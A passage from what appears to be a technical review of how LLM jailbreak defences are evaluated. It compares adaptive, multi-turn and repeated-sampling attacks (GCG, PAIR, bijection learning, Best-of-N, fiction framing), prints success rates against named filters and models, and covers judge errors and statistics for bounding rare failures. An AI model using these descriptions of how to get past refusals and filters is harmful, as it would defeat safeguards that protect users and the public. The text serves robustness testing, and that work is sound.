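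For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on three of the defences and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The human attackers' success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. They broke 70.4% of requests on the fourth defence, CYGNET, although its developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried. CYGNET had looked more robust than a related defence, RR, in automated tests, but the human attackers broke CYGNET more often. The automated attacks were therefore a poor guide to both how robust each defence was and which was more robust.

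All six attacks used a single message, so they did not test longer conversations, which made up 91.6% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests. This doesn't prove that the extra messages made the attacks succeed, because human attackers could also draw on their experience and judgement, and the study had no group limited to one message. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison of people and machines. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared generated single messages with generated conversations for the same harmful goals, without human attackers, and found that the conversations exposed more failures.

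Newer models also look much safer if an evaluator stops after one attempt. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, for example, the attacker tries to get an AI agent to reveal a password. Three models served as both attackers and defenders in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds:

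| Defending model | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so even the right-hand column probably understates what a patient attacker could do.

In these rounds, the attacker had access to earlier attempts, but the defender started a new conversation each time. When Jain and colleagues gave the defender access to the earlier rounds in three scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. A longer conversation can evidently help the defender too, presumably because a series of suspicious requests is easier to recognise than a single one. Evaluators need to test both gradual conversations and repeated fresh attempts.

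The attackers' improvement over 15 rounds could come from having more tries or from learning between them. Jain and colleagues separated the two by giving attackers the same limit of 15 attempts, with or without a record of what had happened before. Attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none. The sample is small, but this is unusually direct evidence that learning between attempts helps attackers beyond the number of tries they get.

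They also replayed successful attack sequences unchanged, which is roughly how a static attack set works. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of replays on the model they had originally worked on, but only 11.8% on the other two models. As with the old suffixes from Vicuna, a low success rate for such a set may only show that its attacks don't transfer.

A defence can also look perfect if the tests leave out one kind of attack. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original instructions over later text that contradicted them. In two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, such as with a message changing a reviewer's score, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a third scenario, about revealing a secret password, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change.

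### Is one strong attack enough?

Nasr and colleagues broke these defences without trying hundreds of configurations. They attacked each one with the automated method they thought most likely to work, and added a second automated method for RPO and human attackers for the defences tested on AgentDojo. This suggests evaluators should put their effort into one strong attack and not worry much about breadth.

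*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated conversational attacks. It first allowed each attack up to 50 exchanges with the target model, then limited it to 10, with fewer retries. On each of four target models, the success rates of three attacks fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points. One of them, Chain of Attack, fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5. An evaluator who ran all five attacks under the tighter limits could have found fewer failures than one who ran only Chain of Attack under the looser ones, despite testing more attacks.

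Zhang and colleagues also compared an attack that plans many strategies in advance with one that repeatedly samples conversations from a single strategy. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates. The number of named strategies in a test is therefore a poor measure of its breadth, since one flexible strategy can produce very different conversations.

But to choose a strong attack, a team has to know which attacks are likely to work. Nasr and colleagues had several methods available, had studied how each defence worked, and included some of the most experienced people in the field. They used GCG on only one of the twelve defences because they consider gradient methods unreliable for language models. A less experienced team might have spent its whole budget on GCG and concluded that several defences were robust.

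AutoAttack's results illustrate how much the choice of attack matters. The most reliable of its four attacks was never as much as 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any model. For the other three, the largest gaps were between 59 and 89 points, so relying on any one of them could have greatly overstated a model's robustness. In Croce and Hein's main results, combining all four attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the best single attack on each model. The benefit of breadth therefore came almost entirely from including the right attack for each model, rather than from adding up different attacks' successes.

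Combining the successes of different attackers may matter more for language models. Jain and colleagues counted the distinct successful inputs found by their three attacking models. Against Gemini, the best attacker found 24 and all three together found 53. Against the other two defenders, combining the attackers raised the totals from 15 to 25 and from 16 to 30. But three attackers also had three times as many contests as one, and the study doesn't show how many inputs the best attacker would have found with that many, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than variety.

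How much breadth an evaluator needs also depends on the claim. One strong attack is enough to show that a defence fails. A claim that a defence is robust covers attacks that nobody has tried, and the evaluator doesn't know which kind might succeed, so they have to try several kinds and put real effort into each. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break the defence does not prove that it is robust.

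### How strong an attacker should the test assume?

Developers could reasonably reply that few real attackers have the time or computing power that some of Nasr and colleagues' methods required. The reinforcement learning attack ran 32 sessions of up to five attempts for each test case and retrained the attacking model on the results. When searching for ways past a filter, they also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score, which users wouldn't normally see.

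They agree that filters can be useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. In their competition, only 0.2–0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. Someone who tries only a few prompts against such a system will usually fail.

These rates are hard to interpret, though, because attackers sometimes did better against a defended system than an undefended one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against the Spotlighting defence and 28.8% succeeded without it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker. Probably different people attempted the two challenges, or people put more effort into one of them. Differences like these could also exaggerate the benefit of a defence such as MELON.

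The successful attacks also needed only modest resources. When the automated search on AgentDojo worked, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they make attacks look somewhat easier than they were. In the study by Li and colleagues, a successful human attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, which is long enough to deter an idle user but not somebody who seriously wants the answer.

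Developers can make repeated attempts harder by limiting queries or suspending accounts that keep triggering a filter. Li and colleagues put no penalty on the number of queries and suggest that future defences explore rate limits. A search that needs 100 queries would be much less useful to an attacker whose account is closed after ten. Such limits are probably the best argument that adaptive tests exaggerate the practical risk, but they apply only to models that a company runs on its own servers, and attackers may be able to open new accounts.

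An attack also needs to be discovered only once. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that an attack that works on a particular model will often work on it again, so a skilled attacker can publish a prompt for casual users to copy. Developers therefore can't assume that only experts will use the attacks that experts find. A filter that blocks known prompts may stop casual misuse until a better prompt starts to circulate.

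Filters can also make a model less useful. PIGuard was the hardest of the four filters to beat, but adding it to Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 74% to 39%. With PromptGuard, the model still completed 72%, but the adaptive search got past the filter 94% of the time. PromptGuard might be a sensible choice for a developer worried mainly about casual misuse, and a static set of circulating prompts would be a fair test of that choice. The same test would be much too weak for a system that has to keep weapons instructions from someone willing to spend an evening trying to get them.

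## How much do settings, repeated tries and scoring errors change the result?

Changing only an attack's settings can move its success rate on the same model from 0% to 81%. Repeating the attack or using a different judge can have an effect of similar size. Two evaluators can therefore test the same model with the same attack family and reach opposite conclusions.

### Nine configurations of PAIR

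Maple and colleagues, in their paper on single-configuration success rates, ran PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt. They used the three templates that PAIR's developers released, which tell the attacking model to disguise the request with role-play, a logical argument or an appeal to authority. They gave each template one, two or three rounds to succeed, which makes nine configurations.

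The targets were Mistral-7B, an older open model, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small one. The table gives the percentage of 100 HarmBench requests that PAIR broke:

| Template | Mistral, 1 round | Mistral, 2 | Mistral, 3 | Qwen3, 1 round | Qwen3, 2 | Qwen3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
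| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

The last row shows the share of requests that at least one of the three templates broke. An evaluator who ran only the role-play template for three rounds would report a success rate of 53% on Mistral. Adding the other two templates raises the share of broken requests to 88%.

Maple and colleagues also propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), which compares the best configuration with the average one:

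VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

A VSM of 0 means all the configurations do equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one does far better than most. On Mistral, the best of the nine PAIR configurations scores 69% and the mean is 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. On Qwen3 it is 0.312.

### Thirty-six configurations of bijection learning

Bijection learning teaches the model a made-up code through examples in the prompt, then sends the harmful request in that code. Maple and colleagues varied the number of teaching examples and the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged. Six values of each gave 36 configurations, which they ran on the same 100 requests:

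| Model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.94% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.08% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.69% | 0.842 | 43% |

The Llama result should worry evaluators most. The best single configuration succeeded on 17% of the requests, which makes the model look fairly robust to this attack, but 43% of the requests succeeded under at least one configuration.

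In the Mistral configuration that reached 81%, the code left all 26 letters unchanged, so by the paper's own definition the request stayed in plain text. Together, the six configurations of this kind broke 95% of requests, and the 30 that did encode the request added only five percentage points. On Qwen3, encoding added two points. The teaching examples may have weakened refusal by themselves, or these models may answer many of the requests anyway. It is hard to tell, because Maple and colleagues give no success rate for the plain requests. Encoding mattered more on Llama, where it raised the share of requests broken by at least one configuration from 31% to 43%.

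The VSM also depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 configurations never worked. Without them, the mean rises to 27.3% and the VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.66, although the attack and the model are the same. Adding settings that never work makes an attack look more erratic but doesn't change union coverage. A VSM therefore means little without a list of every configuration tried, which Maple and colleagues ask researchers to provide.

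Maple and colleagues accept that the best configuration's success rate is meaningful. They argue that the other measures, the mean and the union, still matter even if attackers favor the best configuration, because an attacker who fails on one request can switch to another configuration, and a developer who defends against only the best one may leave other requests exposed.

### Do different templates break different requests?

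Maple and colleagues describe the PAIR templates as complementary because the union is so much larger than the best single result. A simple calculation shows how much to read into this. If the three templates succeeded independently of one another, the expected union on Mistral after three rounds would be

1 − (1 − 0.53) × (1 − 0.55) × (1 − 0.69) = 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93.4%

The observed union was 88%, which points to some overlap: requests that resist one template are somewhat more likely to resist the others. The same calculation for the other cases gives this:

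| Model and rounds | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 1 round | 48.9% | 48% |
| Mistral, 2 rounds | 78.8% | 75% |
| Mistral, 3 rounds | 93.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 1 round | 67.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3, 2 rounds | 91.9% | 88% |
| Qwen3, 3 rounds | 96.5% | 93% |

The union falls slightly short of the prediction in all six cases. It would exceed the prediction if each template specialised in requests that the others couldn't break. So the templates break different requests, but no more than three unrelated attacks with the same success rates would. Luck can also produce this pattern, because an attack with a large random element breaks a different set of requests each time it runs.

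### More configurations also mean more tries

The main objection to the study is that it compared unequal numbers of tries. The best PAIR configuration ran once on each request, while the union of three templates had three runs. For bijection learning, the union had 36 tries per request and the best configuration had one. The researchers didn't rerun the best configuration equally often, so the results don't show that variety matters.

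The published figures limit what such a control could have found. If the authority template were run three separate times on Mistral and the outcome for each request never changed, the runs would together break 69% of requests, the same as one run. If every request had the same 69% chance of breaking each time, they would break 1 − 0.31³ = 97%. The true figure lies between these two, but the 88% from three different templates does too, so the data can't show whether three templates break more requests than one template used three times.

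Another study suggests that rerunning PAIR would have produced successful attacks on quite a few more requests. Xu and colleagues generated ten PAIR prompts for each of twelve harmful questions, and for nine of the questions some prompts succeeded and others failed. Only ReNeLLM, which also uses a second model to write prompts, was less consistent. The template and searched suffix from Andriushchenko and colleagues gave mixed results on just one question, so repeating that attack would add little.

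Even an unchanged prompt can give very different results. Angell and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). For most prompts the scores didn't vary, but nearly one prompt in five received both a 0 and a 1, and about a quarter had a gap of at least 0.75 between their highest and lowest scores. An evaluator who samples only one response would record such a prompt as a success or a failure largely by chance. Some of this variation could come from the judge, which was a language model.

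Repeating a plain harmful request can produce a harmful answer without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 such requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, their strictest judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, it found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. An attack that needed 100 tries per request to reach 50% on this model would therefore be no better than repeating the plain requests.

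The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which places the request inside layers of science fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. On Vicuna, rewording won by 64% to 32% when it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

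### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking is an attack that makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends each version to the model, and stops when one gets a harmful answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. It also found that models given lists of successful and failed versions could not identify what distinguished them. We would expect these results if most successes were due to chance.

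An evaluator can spend the same number of queries on many versions with one response each, or on fewer versions with several responses each. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between these two approaches. With one response per version, the overall success curve depends only on the average success rate across versions, so evaluators need several responses per version to tell whether some versions are reliably better than others.

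The same paper disputes an earlier finding that the success rate follows a clean power law, a regular curve that would let evaluators predict the result of thousands of tries from a hundred. Requests differ in difficulty, and the easy ones break first. Suppose half of the requests have a 20% chance of breaking on each try and the other half have a 0.2% chance. Fifty tries would break nearly all of the easy half but only about 10% of the hard half, or 55% overall. Putting the average chance of 10.1% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K would instead give 99.5%.

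Repeated tries also change how defences compare. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each attack 100 tries at each of 100 requests. On Gemma 2 9B, a defence called SAGE, which asks the model to assess the request before answering, stopped 99.8% of tries, while Llama Guard stopped 95.6%. However, SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and Llama Guard on 10. SAGE let through only about 20 of the 10,000 tries, but these were spread over more requests than the 440 or so that Llama Guard let through.

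Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the control that the PAIR study lacks. Against a classifier that screens prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, 100 repeats of one fixed prompt succeeded on 13 of the 100 requests, and 100 varied prompts succeeded on 57. This is probably because a classifier with no randomness gives the same verdict on the same prompt every time, so an attacker has to change the prompt to get a new one. SAGE's verdict comes from the model's own sampled output, so an attacker can get a new one by repeating the prompt. Whether varied prompts work better than repeated ones therefore depends on the defence.

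Repeated tries may add almost no information if the settings make the model give nearly the same response each time. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model with its temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of small numerical effects from running several queries together. Each response looked normal, so the text of the responses didn't reveal the mistake. The researchers fixed it by raising the temperature and rerunning everything, and they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count may indicate this mistake, but it can also occur when a filter blocks every try and returns the same refusal message.

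### False alarms add up

A judge sometimes marks a harmless response as a successful jailbreak. If this happens on 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then the chance of at least one false alarm in 36 tries is

1 − 0.99^36 = 30%

False alarms alone would make a model that never gave a harmful answer appear to fail on 30% of requests. More tries make union coverage more sensitive to false alarms but less sensitive to missed jailbreaks, because when several tries at a request succeed, the judge has to detect only one of them.

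The 36 configurations of bijection learning allow a rough check on this worry. On Llama 3.1 8B, the judge flagged none of the 2,400 responses from 24 of the configurations. A steady 1% error rate would have produced about 24 false alarms. The model probably couldn't follow the code in those configurations, and its confused replies didn't look harmful. In the other 12, the judge flagged 97 of 1,200 responses, and those 97 cover all 43 requests in the union. Nobody compared them with human judgements, so the true union could be noticeably smaller.

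In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 responses labelled by humans. The HarmBench classifier, the kind of judge that Maple and colleagues used, found 97.4% of the real jailbreaks, but only 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real jailbreaks. When three general chat models were used as judges, between 81% and 94% of the responses they flagged were real jailbreaks. However, they found only between 6% and 65% of the jailbreaks, so a defence could look almost perfect just because the evaluator chose the judge that found 6%.

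The share of flagged responses that are false alarms also rises as real jailbreaks become rarer. Suppose a judge flags 97% of harmful responses and 2% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are harmful, it flags 485 real jailbreaks and 10 harmless responses. If only 20 are harmful, it flags about 19 real jailbreaks and 20 harmless responses, so about half of the apparent successes are false. Real jailbreaks are usually rare when somebody runs many configurations against a strong defence, and the judge may have passed its accuracy check on a sample with far more of them.

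### How well do judges do on jailbreak responses?

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 859 responses covering 15 seed requests, ten attacks and 12 systems. The judge labelled 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

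These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would rate at least 37.9% of any system's responses unsafe, even if the system always refused. The benchmark's overall figure under attack was 18.65%. Its responses presumably include a much larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the labelled sample did. The sample shows that the judge often misclassifies difficult responses, but it can't be used to correct the published scores.

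The human labels have limits as well. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and agreed closely on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but one person labelled nearly all the rest. Two of the benchmark's attacks don't appear in the sample. MLCommons also left out the attack that the judge couldn't assess, so it had no score for the content framing and deception category.

A more cautious judge still makes more errors in some subjects than in others. The one that Timm and colleagues used rarely raised false alarms, but it missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks succeeded equally often in both subjects, a model would look safer on biology.

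*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. On a balanced selection of these, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges may do better on ordinary test results, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals and left the hard cases. But flagged responses determine the success rate, and false alarms inflated it more for Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, than for other attacks.

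### StrongREJECT and answers that don't help

StrongREJECT, a benchmark and judge from 2024, was a response to the weakness of keyword matching, the simple search for refusal phrases. Its judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

A refusal is coded as 1, which makes the score zero. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63. An answer that doesn't refuse but offers nothing specific is supposed to count as a refusal.

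Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and found that the average success rate depended heavily on the scoring method. It was 68.3% by keyword matching, 20.0% by an older trained classifier, and 26.8% by a Qwen3 model with the StrongREJECT instructions. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was the highest of the eight by keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest by the StrongREJECT instructions (2.7%). When the researchers read Vicuna's final responses to this attack, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

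StrongREJECT improves on keyword matching, but it may still give a high score to an answer that is convincing but wrong. Its instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which probably causes some false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues used a different judge model from the original, so the original accuracy checks don't apply to their version.

The threshold for how much help counts as harmful can affect the result as much as the judge's accuracy. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues counted attacks as successful on 67 of 100 requests. When they required details someone could act on, the number fell to 24. In the same test on Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 15 to 1. Both thresholds are valid, but a developer worried about weapons instructions would want the count from the stricter one, while a developer worried about harassment might reasonably prefer the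 other.

### Fiction and garbled answers

Role-play prompts often produce stories, and some other attacks produce broken or repetitive text. If judges make different errors when scoring these two kinds of output, a comparison between attack families will be inaccurate even when every attack gets the same number of tries.

Some evidence suggests that scoring errors change the measured success of attacks that use fiction. DeepInception's science fiction prompts succeeded in 66% of cases when scored by keyword matching, in 37.3% when scored with the StrongREJECT instructions, and in none when scored by the trained classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also found that language-model judges misclassified harmful content inside fiction. A judge may treat a recipe as part of the story when a character recites it, even though a reader could still copy it.

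MLCommons tries to avoid this by separately scoring whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. A story that describes a crime neutrally and without useful detail passes, but one with working instructions fails. The separation makes sense but is hard to apply. Agreement among the nine reviewers was only 0.54 on acceptance and 0.63 on usable help, well below their agreement on the final verdict.

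Garbled text seems more likely to cause false alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each plain request, every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but some of these answers were incoherent strings of words related to the request. Xu and colleagues found that judges relied too heavily on cues such as "sure". Zhang and colleagues did not use a safety classifier as their judge because it reacted to harmful wording that the model merely repeated. On their encoded prompts, the success rates from the classifier differed from those of their chosen judge by up to 40 percentage points, in both directions.

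This could make role-play look weaker than it is, and make suffixes and Best-of-N look stronger. The size of the bias is unknown because *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N but no fixed role-play prompts, and the studies that include fiction have too few human labels to measure errors for each attack.

### Separating the effects

A fair test of variety needs the same number of tries in every arm. An evaluator with 36 configurations could send each request 36 times in plain form, 36 times with the best single configuration, and once with each of the 36. The difference between the plain requests and the best configuration measures what the attack adds. The difference between the best configuration and the full set measures what variety adds. With 100 requests, this takes 10,800 responses, three times as many as Maple and colleagues collected for each model.

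The evaluator should choose the best configuration on separate requests, since the highest score among 36 on any one set will be partly due to luck. MLCommons did this with about 15 development requests that don't appear in the benchmark. Attacks that use the same number of responses can also require different amounts of computation. The report should therefore include PAIR's extra calls to its attacking model and GCG's gradient calculations.

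Attacks that already have different numbers of saved responses are still comparable at a smaller number of tries. If M responses to a request include k successes, the chance that N of them, picked at random, contain at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 responses, ten tries would include a success 19% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use this formula, which doesn't assume that all requests are equally hard. It only works if the responses are genuinely separate attempts. It doesn't suit PAIR's successive rounds, where each prompt depends on the response before it, so there the evaluator has to repeat the whole attack.

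Repeating the entire test with new random seeds shows how much the final figure varies by chance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that 100 responses within one run still count as one run. They recommend keeping the result for every request, because attacks may succeed on different requests in two runs with the same success rate.

The same judge should score every arm, and preferably it should not be the model that guided the attack, because a search can get high scores from the model guiding it without getting useful answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods using the same underlying model wherever possible. That model is uncensored, since a safety-trained judge may refuse to process harmful text.

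*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm. If the judge flags 40% of responses and people confirm half of those, the corrected rate is 20%. This is reasonable for a rate per attempt but too crude for union coverage, because a request with ten flagged responses is much more likely to be truly broken than a request with one. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request, which removes many false alarms but can discard a real failure that happens only once in a thousand tries.

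Reading the rare successes is better when there are few enough of them. The whole union for Llama 3.1 8B comes from 97 flagged responses, which one person could read in an afternoon. Larger tests could use a fast judge for everything and a slower one for whatever it flags. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a judge made of several cooperating models came within 0.34 percentage points of the human-judged success rate but used about 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard. People should also read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed as safe, including some stories, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal jailbreaks the judge missed.

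## How many attack configurations are enough?

No fixed number of configurations is enough, because the answer depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Evaluators usually want to make one of three claims about a defence:

- It withstands every attack on a stated list.
- Further attacks of the kinds tested would rarely succeed.
- Breaking it takes more than a stated amount of effort.

The claim about a list is the easiest to support, since the evaluator only has to run everything on the list and report the result. OpenAI's figure of 91.5% for Astra is one such claim. Another is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model complied with none of the harmful cyber requests an outside partner sent, both plain and with 30 public jailbreaks. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks that it found in earlier testing. This can catch an old weakness that returns in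 a new model, but it gives no evidence about attacks that aren't on the list.

### When new configurations stop finding new failures

An accumulation curve can help an evaluator decide when to stop adding attack configurations. It plots the number of seed requests broken by at least one configuration against the number of configurations tried. In a hypothetical test on 100 requests, ten suffix configurations might break 12, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 new requests in turn. The curve flattens at 22 after the fifth configuration, so an eleventh suffix configuration of the same sort would probably add little.

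The order of the configurations affects the shape of the curve. Maple and colleagues start their curves for PAIR and bijection learning with the best configuration, then keep adding whichever one breaks the most new requests. A curve drawn this way always flattens because the least useful configurations come last. It shows how few configurations would have been enough in hindsight, but not whether to run more.

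For that, the evaluator should average over all possible orders. If m of the n configurations broke a given request, then k configurations picked at random would include at least one that broke it with probability

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for all the requests gives the height of the average curve at k. The last step of this curve is equal to the number of requests that exactly one configuration broke, divided by n. For example, if 36 configurations leave nine such requests, the last configuration added 9/36 = 0.25 requests on average. The evaluator could then expect roughly one new broken request from the next four configurations of the same sort.

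A flat curve is not evidence about other attack families. If the evaluator in the invented test now tried a role-play prompt, it could easily get the model to comply with 60 requests, most of which the earlier attacks had failed on.

A flat curve can mislead even within one attack family. In the bijection learning tests on Mistral, the 15 configurations that changed at least 16 letters and taught the code with two or more examples broke none of the 100 requests. Testing only those would have produced 1,500 responses and a flat curve at zero, yet the other 21 configurations together broke all 100 requests. Six configurations with only one teaching example broke 96 of them. The random order therefore has to cover the full range of settings.

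The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has released a tool for deciding when to stop an evaluation. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool stops sampling when the estimated score is precise enough or when the uncertainty has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as maths problems, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the scores. These weren't jailbreak tests, where successes are often much rarer. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

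### What 300 failures in a row can show

The claim that further attacks would rarely succeed needs statistics. Suppose an evaluator makes n independent tries, each with the same probability p of success, and none succeeds. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 300 tries, p is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

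| Tries without a success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Successes this allows in a million tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if all 300 attacks in a test fail, the result is still consistent with a 1% success rate, or 10,000 successes in a million attempts. A popular chat assistant could easily receive a million attempts.

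The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the 300 tries consist of three configurations on 100 requests each, and success depends mainly on the configuration, the evaluator effectively has three observations. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%, so nearly two-thirds of similar configurations could work. Running 300 different configurations on one request each takes the same number of responses and supports the 1% bound much better.

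Jailbreaks that the judge misses also loosen the bound. The judge Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of them, and at that rate a 1% bound on flagged successes becomes a bound of about 1.3% on real ones.

### Estimating the kinds of attack nobody has found

When some attacks succeed, the evaluator can use them to estimate what the test has missed. Suppose someone sorts 200 successful attacks by the trick each one uses and finds 25 kinds, of which six appear once, three appear twice and the rest appear more often.

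The Good–Turing estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the fraction of the sample made up of items seen exactly once, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it. In this example it is

6 / 200 = 3%

About 3% of further successes should therefore be of a kind that hasn't appeared yet. A kind seen only once was nearly missed, so the number of such kinds indicates how often new kinds are still appearing.

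Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area, gives the total number of kinds:

25 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 31

Here 6 is the number of kinds seen once and 3 is the number seen twice. The result is a lower estimate, because even many extremely rare kinds would barely appear in the sample. Together, the two estimates suggest that at least six kinds are missing from the sample and that they make up about 3% of successes.

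These numbers are uncertain because they depend on a few rare kinds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any independent sample. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

With N = 200 successes and γ = 0.05, this comes to 36 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows the true share of unseen kinds to be as high as 39%. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case. Reducing the guaranteed margin to one percentage point would still take about 260,000 successes.

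The definition of a kind can change the estimate even more. If every differently worded prompt counts as its own kind, nearly every success will be the only one of its kind and the estimate will approach 100%. If the only kinds are "role-play", "suffix" and "other", each will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. The evaluator should settle the definition before counting, and a sensible choice is to put two attacks in the same kind if one fix would stop both.

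The same estimators suit fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of random inputs. The kinds are distinct crashes or parts of the code that the inputs reach, and the estimate helps testers decide whether another night of fuzzing is worthwhile. A computer can recognise a new part of the code automatically, but a person has to judge whether two jailbreaks use the same trick. Many fuzzers also generate new inputs from old ones that found something, so their samples aren't fully independent either.

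### Attackers don't choose at random

All these calculations assume that future attempts will resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for ordinary users who occasionally ask something harmful, but a poor assumption for attackers, who learn from each attempt.

A success rate measured without feedback can be a very poor guide to the rate when the attacker has feedback, as the contests run by Jain and colleagues showed. A random guess opens a lock with four ten-digit wheels one time in 10,000, but somebody who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 40 guesses. GCG gets similar feedback from its loss, and PAIR gets it from the model's responses.

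Attackers also repeat whatever works. A jailbreak that random sampling would find once in a million tries is rare only until somebody posts it online. For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply to the 2,000 submissions in Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5. None succeeded, which would give an upper bound of 0.15% if the submissions were independent, but one participant with a good idea could have produced many successes in a row.

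### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

An evaluator can learn more from failed attacks by measuring how close each one came to succeeding. A query that a model refuses ten times in a row may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, and this chance varies a lot between queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They test a few hundred queries and use the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands.

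They first convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

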